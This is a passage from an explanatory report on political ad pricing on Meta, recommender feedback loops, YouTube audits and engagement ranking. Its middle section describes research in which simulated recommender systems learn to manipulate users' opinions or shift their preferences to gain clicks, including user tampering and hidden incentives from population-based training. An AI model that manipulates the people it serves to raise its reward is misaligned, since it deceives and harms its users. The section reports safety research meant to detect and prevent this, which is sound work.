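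The skew disappeared when the researchers targeted people who had donated to political campaigns, with no statistically significant difference between the three ads. The researchers suggested that Facebook might have known too little about these donors to predict their responses. Another possibility is that donors follow politics closely enough to click on either side's ads. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and it used only two donor audiences, compared with four for registered voters.

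The researchers next selected audiences that Facebook itself had classed as likely to engage with liberal or conservative content, and the skew returned. In one comparison, liberals made up over 60% of the people who saw the Sanders ads and 25% of those who saw the Trump ads. The skew appeared even though the campaign's goal this time was Reach, which prioritizes the number of people who see an ad over clicks.

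To measure prices, they ran the ads for a week and limited each person to one view, which pushed Facebook to show the ads to the whole audience. The first-day results for conservatives were as follows.

| Ad shown to conservatives | People reached | Price per thousand impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

Among conservatives, the Sanders ad cost 40% more than the Trump ad. (The earlier example uses rounded versions of these two prices, so the similarity is not evidence.) Among liberals, the Trump ad cost more, and by the end of the week its price was over $40 per thousand people, compared with $21 for the Sanders ad. The neutral ad cost about the same in both groups.

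Prices also rose as an ad reached more of its audience. Reaching the first thousand liberals with the Sanders ad cost about $5, and reaching the first thousand conservatives cost about $10. After the ad had reached 10,000 people in each group, the next thousand liberals cost about $15 and the next thousand conservatives about $37. Even so, a campaign that kept paying could reach most of its opponents. After seven days the Sanders ad had reached 17,964 conservatives, 18% fewer than the Trump ad had.

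Users might have caused these results themselves, by liking the ads they agreed with and hiding the others. To test this, the researchers made three copies of an ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote. The copies looked the same to users, and anyone who clicked landed on the same government website. But Facebook's software inspects the page that an ad links to, and the researchers' server sent it the Trump campaign's page for one copy, the Sanders campaign's page for another and a neutral page for the third.

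Delivery still depended on which page Facebook's software had inspected. In one conservative audience, the copy with the Sanders page cost 1.5 times as much per person as the copy with the Trump page. In the matching liberal audience, the Trump copy cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders copy. Users saw no difference between the copies, so at least part of the skew must come from a prediction Facebook makes in advance. Users' reactions may add to the skew later, since ads in the week-long test tended to cost less when a larger share of the reactions to them were positive.

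These results come from one team's ads for two candidates on one platform in 2019. The audiences were small, and the skew was weaker in those with more than 10,000 daily users. The team got similar results when it repeated parts of the experiment from a second account, with budgets from $10 to $100, or with the rival ads running separately. Budgets this small are common, as earlier research had found that 82% of political ads on Facebook cost less than $100. But the Trump campaign was then spending over $1 million a week, and a test this small cannot show how much of the penalty applied to a campaign of that size.

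The price of reaching conservatives also doesn't measure how many of them would have changed their minds. Experiments such as the later one that removed political ads from people's feeds are better suited to that question. Ali and colleagues cite research in which exposure to the other side's politicians appeared to make people more partisan.

### Identical ads from different parties

Votta, Dobber and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Reach*, kept the message the same and varied the account, the reverse of the American researchers' design. Three Dutch parties agreed to run 135 ads with identical text and images from their official pages before the 2022 municipal elections.

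*Algorithmic Microtargeting?* (2023), a set of slides by Votta, Dobber and colleagues, describes the same experiment in detail. The parties were GroenLinks (the Greens), the PvdA (social democrats) and the centre-right VVD, whose leader was then prime minister. Each ran 45 ads for a week at €2 a day per ad. Eight of the nine audiences came in pairs, such as people with and without an interest in the environment, and the ninth had no targeting.

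Before the ads ran, the researchers registered their expectations. Audiences for whom an ad was more relevant should cost less, and so should ads from parties with more supporters. Neither prediction held up well:

- The PvdA paid 9–11% less per thousand people than the others and reached roughly 1,100 to 1,300 more people with each ad, although it was not the party with the most supporters.
- People with an interest in politics cost about the same as people without one.
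- People with an interest in the environment cost more to reach than people without one.

The results did fit the theory in one comparison, where the VVD paid slightly more than the Greens to reach people with environmental interests. For the most part, though, the experiment shows that Meta charged parties different prices for the same ad but does not show why.

This does not contradict the American result, because the Sanders and Trump ads contained partisan content that the software could detect, while the Dutch parties all ran ads with the same wording. Votta acknowledges in later slides that the study covered only three parties and did not vary the content, which earlier work suggests is important.

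Women and people aged 18 to 24 cost all three parties more to reach and saw fewer of their ads. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation could apply here, because shops that want young women as customers raise the price for every party. But the model may also have predicted that these groups would respond less to politics, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Less-educated people also cost more to reach than highly educated people.

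In a larger test during the 2024 European Parliament election, 30 parties in eight countries used their own accounts to run 630 identical ads that encouraged people to vote. Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues report in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?* that the prices parties paid for the same ad within a country differed by up to 27%, but by only 4% on average. The 27% gap was in Flanders, where the social democratic party Vooruit paid more than a small European Christian party.

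Parties tended to pay a little less when the people they reached resembled their voters in age and gender, but the relationship was weak and not always statistically significant. Right-leaning parties may also have paid somewhat less. Each ad had a budget of €1 a day, and the results come from a conference poster, so small differences between parties deserve little weight.

The average gap of 4% is far below the 40% that separated the Sanders and Trump ads. The comparison is rough because the tests differed in country, year and goal as well as content, but it is consistent with the idea that a partisan message matters more than the name of the party paying for it. Even 4% is a real loss for a party with a small budget. Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues point out that parties compete directly for the votes of the same electorate, unlike a firm selling cat toys and one selling dog toys.

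### Evidence from ad libraries

Experimenters can keep everything the same except the factor they want to test, but their ads are few and often bland. Ad libraries, the public databases in which platforms list the ads they have run, contain real campaigns, but parties differ in their messages, timing, budgets and targeting all at once. If one party's ads reach more men, the cause may be the platform's delivery system or the party's own targeting.

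*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) covers more than 80,000 ads from the 2021 German federal election. Parties across the spectrum used targeting, but the people who saw an ad often differed from the audience the party had selected. Populists' ads also earned more impressions per euro than other parties' ads. The paper attributes this to the algorithm, which may be right, since provocative ads could draw more responses and so earn a larger discount. But a party can also get more impressions per euro by targeting people who are cheap to reach.

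The same doubt applies to an analysis of ten Indian elections described in the University of Auckland's *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (2026). In nine of them, Facebook charged the governing Bharatiya Janata Party less than its rivals. The lower prices could result from a large base of supporters who respond to the party's ads, its choice of audiences, or favouritism, and comparing prices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

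Some of the researchers behind the German study later did more to remove the effects of targeting in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined over 110,000 ads from 453 parties and 968 candidates in 25 countries. The ads ran in the three months before the 2024 European elections, before the EU's new rules on political advertising took full effect.

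Men accounted for 54.1% of all views. Populist parties' ads had a more male audience than other parties' ads in 16 of the 22 countries where populists advertised. The widest gap between men and women was in Germany, at 21.3 percentage points. In Estonia, populist ads reached more women than men.

To find out how much of this came from delivery, the researchers looked at ads that did not target either gender. They used regression to separate out the effects of each ad's text and images, the age groups it targeted, its timing, competition from other ads, and the country. The gap between men and women was still 6.2 points wider for populist ads.

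This effect raises the male share of viewers by about 3 points. The abstract describes the increase as about 6 points, but that figure is the change in the male share minus the female share. If 54 of every 100 viewers are men, the gap is 8 points, and adding 6.2 points to it brings the number of men to about 57.

Advertisers' choices may explain part of even that. Bär and colleagues list targeting controls for age groups, but a party that aims at motorsport fans, or uploads a list of its mostly male supporters, can reach more men without selecting a gender. On the other hand, the model controls for ad content, and Ali and colleagues found that Facebook's predictions responded to content, so the controls may have hidden part of the platform's contribution. Bär and colleagues write that the association "may reflect biases" in delivery, and the data do not support a firmer statement.

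Higher ad prices for women cannot alone explain the differences between parties, because they would lead every party to reach fewer women. In Sweden, 71% of viewers of far-right ads were men, but 56% of viewers of far-left ads were women. In Finland, the figures were 61% and 57%. The relevance discount and the parties' own targeting seem more likely explanations. Populist parties in Europe draw more of their votes from men, so a model that correctly predicted responses to ads would reproduce that pattern.

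### What campaigns now leave to the platform

Advertisers once made more of these choices by hand. Facebook's *Understanding Liquidity* (2019), a paper for marketers, recommended that people "take their hands off the controls" and let money flow to the most valuable impressions. Machine learning could decide when and where to show ads, and which call to action would work best for each audience. Meta now offers such tools under the name Advantage+, and its software can also divide a campaign's budget between groups of ads.

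That last option can change an audience considerably. Suppose a campaign for a new tram line has $600, and a thousand views cost $10 from supporters and $20 from opponents. If the campaign spends $300 on each group, it gets 30,000 views from supporters and 15,000 from opponents. If it pools the money and asks for as many views as possible, the software will spend it all on supporters, as long as they remain cheaper. The campaign then gets 60,000 views instead of 45,000, but none from opponents. In practice, prices rise as an audience runs out, so some of the money might eventually go to opponents.

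A campaign that targeted separate political groups could at least see how much it spent on each. If it targeted the whole town as one audience, it might never learn how its spending was divided between them, because the reports Ali and colleagues received broke viewers down by age, gender and location but not by political leaning.

This also complicates the popular proposal to limit narrow targeting. In 2019 Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the US Federal Election Commission, urged platforms to adopt such limits so that a broad public could hear political ads and respond to them. Google soon announced restrictions. Ali and colleagues replied that advertisers with broad audiences may give platforms even more influence over who sees an ad, and Votta and colleagues likewise conclude that limits on targeting would leave price differences in place. The American data partly weaken this argument,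 since the skew was smaller in larger audiences. Ali and colleagues suspect that a large audience contains enough responsive people on both sides to use up a small budget. A campaign with more money would reach less responsive people sooner.

Meta already corrects delivery for some other kinds of ad. After a settlement with the US Department of Justice, it built a system that compares the gender and estimated race of the people who have seen a housing ad with those of everyone eligible to see it. If the two differ, the system adjusts the ad's pacing multiplier, which changes its chances of winning later auctions. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) records that the company extended the correction to US job and credit ads that October. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta can meet its targets by showing an ad less often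 to the favoured group, without showing it to anyone else more often.

A similar correction for political ads could start with gender and age, which Meta usually knows. To balance an ad between left and right, Meta would have to estimate how its users vote, and then decide whether a Green party's ad should reach conservatives as often as it reaches Greens.

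## How recommendations and users change each other over time

Ranked feeds and ad auctions use predictions based on records of what people did before, but what someone saw last month can affect how they respond today. A recommender therefore helps produce the behaviour that engineers later train it to predict.

### The feedback loop

A retired bus driver installs a video app that has no information about him. The app offers him a mixture of videos, and he watches a clip about a proposed tax on diesel cars. That view is added to the training data, the updated model predicts a higher chance that he will watch similar clips, and the app offers him more of them. After two months, the predicted chance has risen from 20% to 60%.

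He may have been likely to watch 60% of such clips from the start, in which case the initial 20% was only the average for new users and the model has learned a fixed taste. Or his interest may have started near 20% and grown because he kept seeing the clips. That would be a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants or clicks on that results from what the system showed. The app's records could look much the same in both cases, and also if the government had announced the tax in the meantime and every diesel owner had become interested. To identify a preference shift, a researcher would need a comparison group of similar viewers, chosen at random, from whom the app withheld the clips.

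Some people define preference change more narrowly. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes it from learning new information. If an app introduces someone to a channel he had never heard of, he may click on its later videos without wanting anything he didn't want before. The distinction matters less for the political content he sees, since he watches the channel either way.

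The audience can also change while every individual stays the same. Imagine a news app with 100 moderate readers, who click on 20% of its furious headlines, and 100 partisans, who click on 50%. The average click rate is 35%. If 80 of the moderates get tired of the headlines and leave, the average rises to 45%, and the app's statistics improve although nobody has changed their mind. Creators also adapt to the results, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, and so do the platform's designers.

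### Russell's claim

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument that this loop pushes users in a particular direction. He writes that a system can get more clicks by changing people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than just showing them what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

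Predictable users are worth more money because a system can avoid showing them articles they won't click. Nadia clicks on half of all left-wing articles and half of all right-wing ones, while Oskar clicks on every left-wing article and no right-wing ones. If the system shows them an even, random mix, both click half the time. Once it has learned their habits, it can get 100 clicks from Oskar for every 100 articles it shows him, but it still gets only 50 from Nadia, so it would double her clicks if it could make her habits like Oskar's.

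In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), Russell described a chain of content that makes users more susceptible to whatever the system can send them later. Each nudge is small, but a person may receive hundreds a day. He qualified the claim as true "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and said that social media companies hold the records that could test it, which outsiders cannot access.

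The person who asked the forum question accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave like this, but doubted that existing ones did, because making people more predictable is hard and any gain might be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. This doubt is partly about the size of the gain, so a numerical model helps.

### A model with twenty showings

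An app shows a user 20 items, one at a time, each either mild or extreme. The user clicks on mild items 30% of the time, however many she has seen. She has a 20% chance of clicking on the first extreme item, and each extreme item she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to 60%.

A system that looks one step ahead compares a 30% chance of a click on a mild item with a 20% chance on an extreme one, and shows the mild item. Because the user has seen nothing extreme, these chances stay the same, so the system shows only mild items. Its expected total over 20 items is 20 × 0.30 = 6.0 clicks.

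A system that plans for all 20 showings does best by showing only extreme items. The first eight have click probabilities of 20%, 25% and so on up to 55%, for 3.0 expected clicks. The other twelve, at 60% each, add 7.2, for a total of 10.2. The system gives up clicks at the start to make the user more likely to click later.

| Showings | Expected clicks, all mild | Expected clicks, all extreme |
|---|---|---|
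| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 10.20 |

The extreme strategy does better from the sixth showing, so a system can choose it without planning months ahead. Engineers often set the planning horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies a click's value by this number once for each step until the click occurs, so with a factor of 0, only the present click counts. In this model, if the showings went on indefinitely, the system would choose extreme items at any factor above about 0.68.

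The incentive also depends on the user being able to change. If her interest in extreme items stayed at 20%, showing only those would bring in 4.0 clicks, and the planning system would choose mild items, as the other system does. The incentive has nothing to do with politics. If the extreme items were instead long explanations of pension reform, which people find dull until they understand the subject, planning ahead would produce a better-informed voter.

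A system that chooses each item only for its immediate expected clicks can still change the user's interests. Suppose the app shows her three extreme items as a test of whether she likes them. This reduces expected clicks by 0.15 but raises her probability of clicking on the next extreme item to 35%. From then on, the system shows her only extreme items, as one that plans ahead would. The same happens if her probability starts at 35%. An outsider who finds that users have drifted towards extreme items therefore can't conclude that the system planned it.

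### Short-sighted training that rewards long-term effects

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the obvious precaution, building systems that consider only the immediate click, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. In the paper, an incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its results.

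One of their tests is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In this version, a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains one point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, meaning future points don't count, so the program should always defect. Simple learning methods did learn to defect.

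Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher because they benefited from their own earlier moves, so the training kept and copied them, even though the objective had not changed. In three of five runs, Q-learning, another common method, also failed without any such selection and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

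The researchers then built a toy news recommender that chose the top article for simulated users. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users' loyalty to the service depended on whether they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Programs with an accuracy below 60% did not have this effect, which suggests that a recommender must predict fairly well before it can benefit from changing its users.

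Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the environment. Their experiment therefore shows that a training method can enlarge such shifts, but not that real readers behave this way, and they did not prove a general theorem. They also tested a remedy that moves programs between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own past actions. It nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did little in the news simulation.

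The finding may also apply outside population-based training. A company that tests several versions of a feed for three months and keeps the one people use most is also selecting by long-term results among programs that each optimize for the short term. If one version happens to make users keener on the feed, the company will tend to keep it, even if none of the engineers knows why. The same feedback loop can arise wherever people's reactions serve as training data, including when companies train chatbots on users' approval.

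### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems that plan ahead by design. These systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. The paper diagrams the causes and effects in this process. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's click and then to the reward, as the designers intended. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if some way of influencing opinions would raise the expected reward.

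Assuming that recommendations can affect opinions, the diagram shows where a system has an opportunity to change them, but it does not prove that any system will learn to do so. A stricter test therefore compares the system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. If they differ, the system exploits user tampering.

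In one study, researchers simulated five users. Each user received 30 recommendations, which could come from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing ones. Because earlier research had found that exposure to opponents' views made people more partisan, the researchers programmed the users to favor their own side more strongly after seeing material from the other.

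The program learned a strategy with three stages. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing items, which they did click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not influence in this way, what they already preferred. It used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training.

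A much cruder program, which recommended the first ten items at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. The small difference in rewards also means that a company in this environment would lose little by ruling out manipulation, and it gives some support to the forum sceptic, who expected changing people to bring small gains compared with finding out what they like.

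### Measuring a shift before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues proposed a way for companies to check a recommender before release. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, uses it to simulate how preferences would change under the new recommender, and compares that change with one that seems harmless.

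The hard part of measuring how a recommender changes people's preferences is choosing what to compare those preferences with. Using people's initial preferences would count any change as suspicious. Another option is to use natural preference shifts, meaning the way preferences would develop if people saw a random selection of items. The measure is then how much the items a user chose would have been worth to her if her preferences had developed that way.

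The test used simulated users whose tastes could move around a circle. Users at two points on the circle chose less randomly, which made them more profitable, so the simulation included Russell's link between predictability and clicks. The scores below are averages over 1,000 users, and higher is better.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
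| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, engagement fell to about 8% below the short-sighted system's level, while the other two scores rose sharply. The results were similar when the researchers trained the penalised system on a model learned from click records, without access to the simulated users' true preferences. A company would have to train its system this way, because it has click records but cannot directly observe users' true preferences.

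The simulation shows that the method can detect and reduce this kind of shift when one exists. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and that real people may change in more complicated ways. They also assumed they knew how users choose between items, but the method still worked fairly well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

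The method also does not determine which changes are bad. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell pointed out that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences too, and that people generally approve of how university changes someone but disapprove of how a cult does. People radicalised by a feed rarely complain, because they think their new views are correct. A random selection is an odd standard for judging such changes. If a feed led someone from football clips to a good statistics course, the measure would flag the change, because random clips would not have led them there.

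### How far ahead deployed systems look

These simulations matter in practice only if real recommenders plan ahead, or if companies select recommenders by their long-term results. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described the use of reinforcement learning for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta that had brought significant gains in real use. Kasirzadeh and Evans also reported that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems. A reply to the forum question describes an experiment in which Facebook used reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. The replier inferred from the choice of method that the system did some short-term planning, and became more concerned. But a system that decides when to send notifications has fewer ways to change someone's politics than one that chooses the videos.

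By contrast, none of the terms discussed above from X's August 2026 formula gives a post credit for making the user more interested in later posts. In the model, this corresponds to optimizing one step ahead. But if X's employees keep changes to the weights when those changes increase use over several months, the company as a whole is optimizing further ahead than its formula.

### The test on YouTube

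YouTube has received more attention in this debate than any other service because it recommends a next video and can play it automatically. Most research on YouTube has examined whether its recommendations lead people step by step towards extremism. This is a simpler claim than Russell's because it doesn't depend on people's preferences changing in the way he describes.

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2020 audit by Ribeiro and co-authors, which found that a viewer could reach extremist videos by following recommendations, even without personalisation. It also cites researchers who described autoplay as a possible route to more extreme material in small steps. These findings show that a route exists, but they do not show how many people follow it or whether those who do were already looking for that material. YouTube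 changed its algorithm in 2019, so evidence from before and after that year concerns different systems.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the system's influence from the viewer's own demand. They used bots that watch videos automatically. Some copied the viewing of real users, while "counterfactual" bots followed fixed rules, such as relying only on recommendations. If a real user went on to watch increasingly partisan videos but the bot that followed YouTube's recommendations did not, the user's own choices must explain the difference.

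On average, relying only on the recommender led to less partisan viewing than real users' choices did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. The researchers also had bots with partisan histories switch to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, sidebar recommendations no longer reflected the partisan history, however long it was, while homepage recommendations changed more gradually. In the earlier version of the paper, Hosseinmardi and five co-authors (2023) concluded that viewing has mostly reflected individual preferences at least since the 2019 changes, with recommendations playing "if anything, a moderating role".

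This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's current system pushes people towards extremes against their inclination. A system that had learned the strategy in the twenty-showing model would keep its keenest viewers on extreme videos instead of steering them away. But less partisan viewing doesn't necessarily mean a more balanced mix of political videos. According to research that Figeac and colleagues cite, YouTube favours entertainment over public affairs, so the recommender may have made the bots' viewing less partisan partly by replacing political videos with non-political ones.

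The bots also have no opinions for a video to change. The comparison can therefore measure what YouTube offers to someone with a given viewing history, but it cannot detect changes in users' preferences.

### Where new viewers start

Figeac and colleagues examined what YouTube shows people it has no data about, which bots that copy established users can't reveal. They ran their study in France from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of the presidential election. Their bots started each session with no history, opened the national news section, picked a video at random, watched for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. In over 12,000 sessions, the bots watched about 59,000 videos and recorded 1.31 million recommendations.

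YouTube favoured its own creators and politically engaged videos over established journalism. Television channels kept some advantage, while newspapers and radio stations did badly. Far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible. Later recommendations in the same session reproduced this imbalance.

The selection was skewed from the first step and stayed that way, rather than becoming more extreme with each step, as in the usual picture of a path to extremism. The bots had no history, so if past behaviour explains the skew, it must be other people's. As in the German audit of X, the politicians at the extremes may have posted more or attracted more viewers. The data are four years old and describe YouTube as it was in early 2022.

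Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people instead of bots. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained records of what they watched on YouTube in between. The surveys asked about willingness to support illegal or violent action on subjects such as abortion and immigration. They classed 158 people as having become considerably more extreme. The analysis included the 52 of these who had watched enough videos, and 286 people whose views had hardly changed.

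The 52 people who became more extreme watched videos whose language was 6.8% higher in anger and 13% higher in grievance than the language in the other group's videos. A feedback loop could produce this difference, but so could a taste for angry videos among people who were already becoming more extreme. Anger and grievance in the videos the 52 watched fell between the first quarter of the year and the last, while anger rose in the other group's videos, which does not fit a simple feedback loop well. The study did not separate the videos people watched because YouTube recommended them from the rest.

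It is also hard to say how many people really changed. Chandio and Nithyanand questioned each participant on two subjects and used only the larger change towards extremism. Even if attitudes only fluctuated at random, the larger of the two changes would on average be towards extremism, so the small average shift they found is weak evidence that people in general became more extreme.

### What studies of existing users miss

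Sceptics can fairly say that the theory goes further than the data support. In 2019, Russell linked recommenders to the resurgence of fascism. Three years later, a paper he co-wrote stated that nobody had measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The simulations assume that people change in ways a system can exploit, and the best causal evidence from YouTube shows a moderating influence.

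Defenders of the theory reply that these studies start too late. By the time researchers collect a viewing history, the person may have used the service for years, and the "user preferences" that explain the viewing may themselves be a product of earlier recommendations. In the twenty-showing model, a researcher who arrives after the eighth extreme item finds someone who clicks on 60% of such items. If a bot copied her history and YouTube then offered it milder videos, the researcher would correctly conclude that her taste was more extreme than the system's suggestions, but this would not explain how she acquired that taste. Because YouTube changed its system in 2019, an audit today also cannot show what the older system did to its users.

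The reply identifies a real gap in the evidence but doesn't fill it. People can also acquire extreme tastes from their families, television or events, and a viewing history doesn't show whether a taste came from these sources or from earlier recommendations. Finding out would require randomising what users are shown from their first day. A platform could give some new users the ordinary recommendations and others a random or chronological selection, wait a year, and then offer everyone the same mixture of videos. If the first group clicked on more extreme videos than the second, the recommendations must have changed them.

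Twitter came close to such an experiment when it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, but the published comparison did not cover how users' tastes developed. A later experiment on X examined users' behaviour and found lasting changes in whom they followed.

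## How ranking and ad revenue change what gets published

The people who write posts also react to the feed, like the campaign staff in the earlier example who stopped posting about housing because their posts on parking reached more people. If thousands of campaigns, editors and hobbyists do the same, the material available to feeds changes for every reader, including those whose own opinions stay the same.

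Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have neglected how repeated ranking changes the messages available to read, and should study this too. Most studies have tested whether a ranked feed changes the people who read it, with mixed results. Clementson treats engagement ranking as a selection environment in which people who post learn which messages spread and write more of those.

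The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in his newsletter, *Never Met a Science*, that the largest effect of social media by far is the audience's influence on producers. He describes producers as either people addicted to audience reactions or profit-maximising companies that watch the numbers platforms give them. He regards the search for effects on individual users as a holdover from the age of broadcasting.

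Ordinary experiments on feeds can't show whether ranking changes what gets published. Suppose researchers move 20,000 of a network's 200 million users to a chronological feed for three months. Publishers keep writing for everyone else, so users on both feeds receive posts from the same pool, in a different order. If the pool has become nastier over the years, the comparison won't reveal it, because the pool is equally nasty for both groups.

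### A model of popularity ranking

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a formal model of how rewards for sharing can favour extreme material.

1. Some question has a true answer, such as how much good a vaccine does. People hold beliefs about it and news items make claims about it. Both are scattered around the truth in a bell curve, so most people and most items are roughly right.
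2. Before clicking, people can see only which side an item is on. Most prefer their own side, and an item near the top of the list gets more clicks than the same item lower down.
3. After reading an item, some people "highlight" it, which means they like or share it. They do this only if the item is close to what they already believe, and people with extreme beliefs do it more often.
4. Each click adds one point to an item's popularity, and each highlight adds a further η points (the Greek letter eta). The software ranks items by popularity, and the next person sees the new order.

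In the simplest version of the third step, the chance that someone is the kind of person who highlights is 1 − exp(−z²/2), where z is how many standard deviations their belief is from the centre. The chance is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

When η is zero, clicks cluster around the truth. As η grows, items that extreme readers like climb the list, and everyone clicks on them more often, moderates included. Germano and colleagues prove that raising η increases engagement, the average distance of what people read from the truth, and the gap between what the two sides read. (The proof assumes that an item's average rank improves in a straight line with its expected popularity, which their simulations support.) The simulations gave these averages:

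| | η = 0 | η = 100 | η = 100, if everyone is equally likely to highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gap between the two sides | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the third step, which assumes that extremists share more readily than moderates. If both groups shared equally readily, a heavy weight on sharing would bring people closer to the truth, because most people start near it. The evidence for the assumption is fairly good for politics. Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million American Facebook users in which people at the two ends of the political spectrum accounted for a disproportionate share of the political news that users passed on. The study found no such pattern for sport and entertainment, so a weight that could damage a feed of election news could still improve a feed of film reviews.

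Adding personalisation to the model widens the gap between the sides and raises engagement further, but hardly affects the distance from the truth. A possible remedy in the model is a tax on each highlight, which would give a platform that maximises engagement a reason to choose a lower η.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested a similar mechanism in interactive experiments with hundreds of people and found the effects named in its title. Both works concern what people read. In Germano and colleagues' model, the set of news items is fixed, so moderate items fall in the ranking but nobody stops writing them.

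Suppose a publisher who has to cover her costs runs two articles, one careful and one inflammatory. Each costs $90 to write and earns $10 per thousand visits. When the site that sends her readers ranks articles by visits alone (η = 0), each article gets 10,000 visits and makes a $10 profit. The site then starts counting each share as 30 visits (η = 30). Of the first thousand readers of each article, 20 share the careful one and 100 share the inflammatory one, so their popularity scores are 1,600 and 4,000. If the higher position brings the inflammatory article 12,000 visits and leaves the careful one with 8,000, the careful article loses $10. The publisher stops commissioning articles like it, so even subscribers who have never used social media no longer get them.

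Reputation, subscribers and professional pride also influence what real publishers write. Research cited by Germano and colleagues found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to be shared at least a hundred times on Facebook. Yet the articles outlets produced were much less concentrated at the extremes than the heavily shared ones, so publishers had not simply matched their output to what people shared most.

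### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the company's product managers. Until then their job had been to show users posts that would interest them, and now it was to get friends and relatives to communicate more with each other. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively consuming content, notably video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

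Facebook also had a less public motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and employees feared that users might eventually leave.

The company measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with points, and organised the feed to produce as many of them as possible.

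| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Four significant comments (120 points) were worth more than a hundred likes. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The system scored posts by newspapers and political parties differently from posts by friends. According to an internal document that Germano and colleagues quote, it gave no value to the chance that a user would like a post by the *New York Times* or Donald Trump. Such posts gained value mainly when a user reshared them and the user's friends then reacted to them or passed them on. The company called these later responses "downstream MSI" and moved posts up the feed if it predicted many of them. A party could therefore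 reach more people by writing posts that supporters would forward and their friends would argue about.

By the company's own measures, the change did much of what it was meant to do. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many people said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

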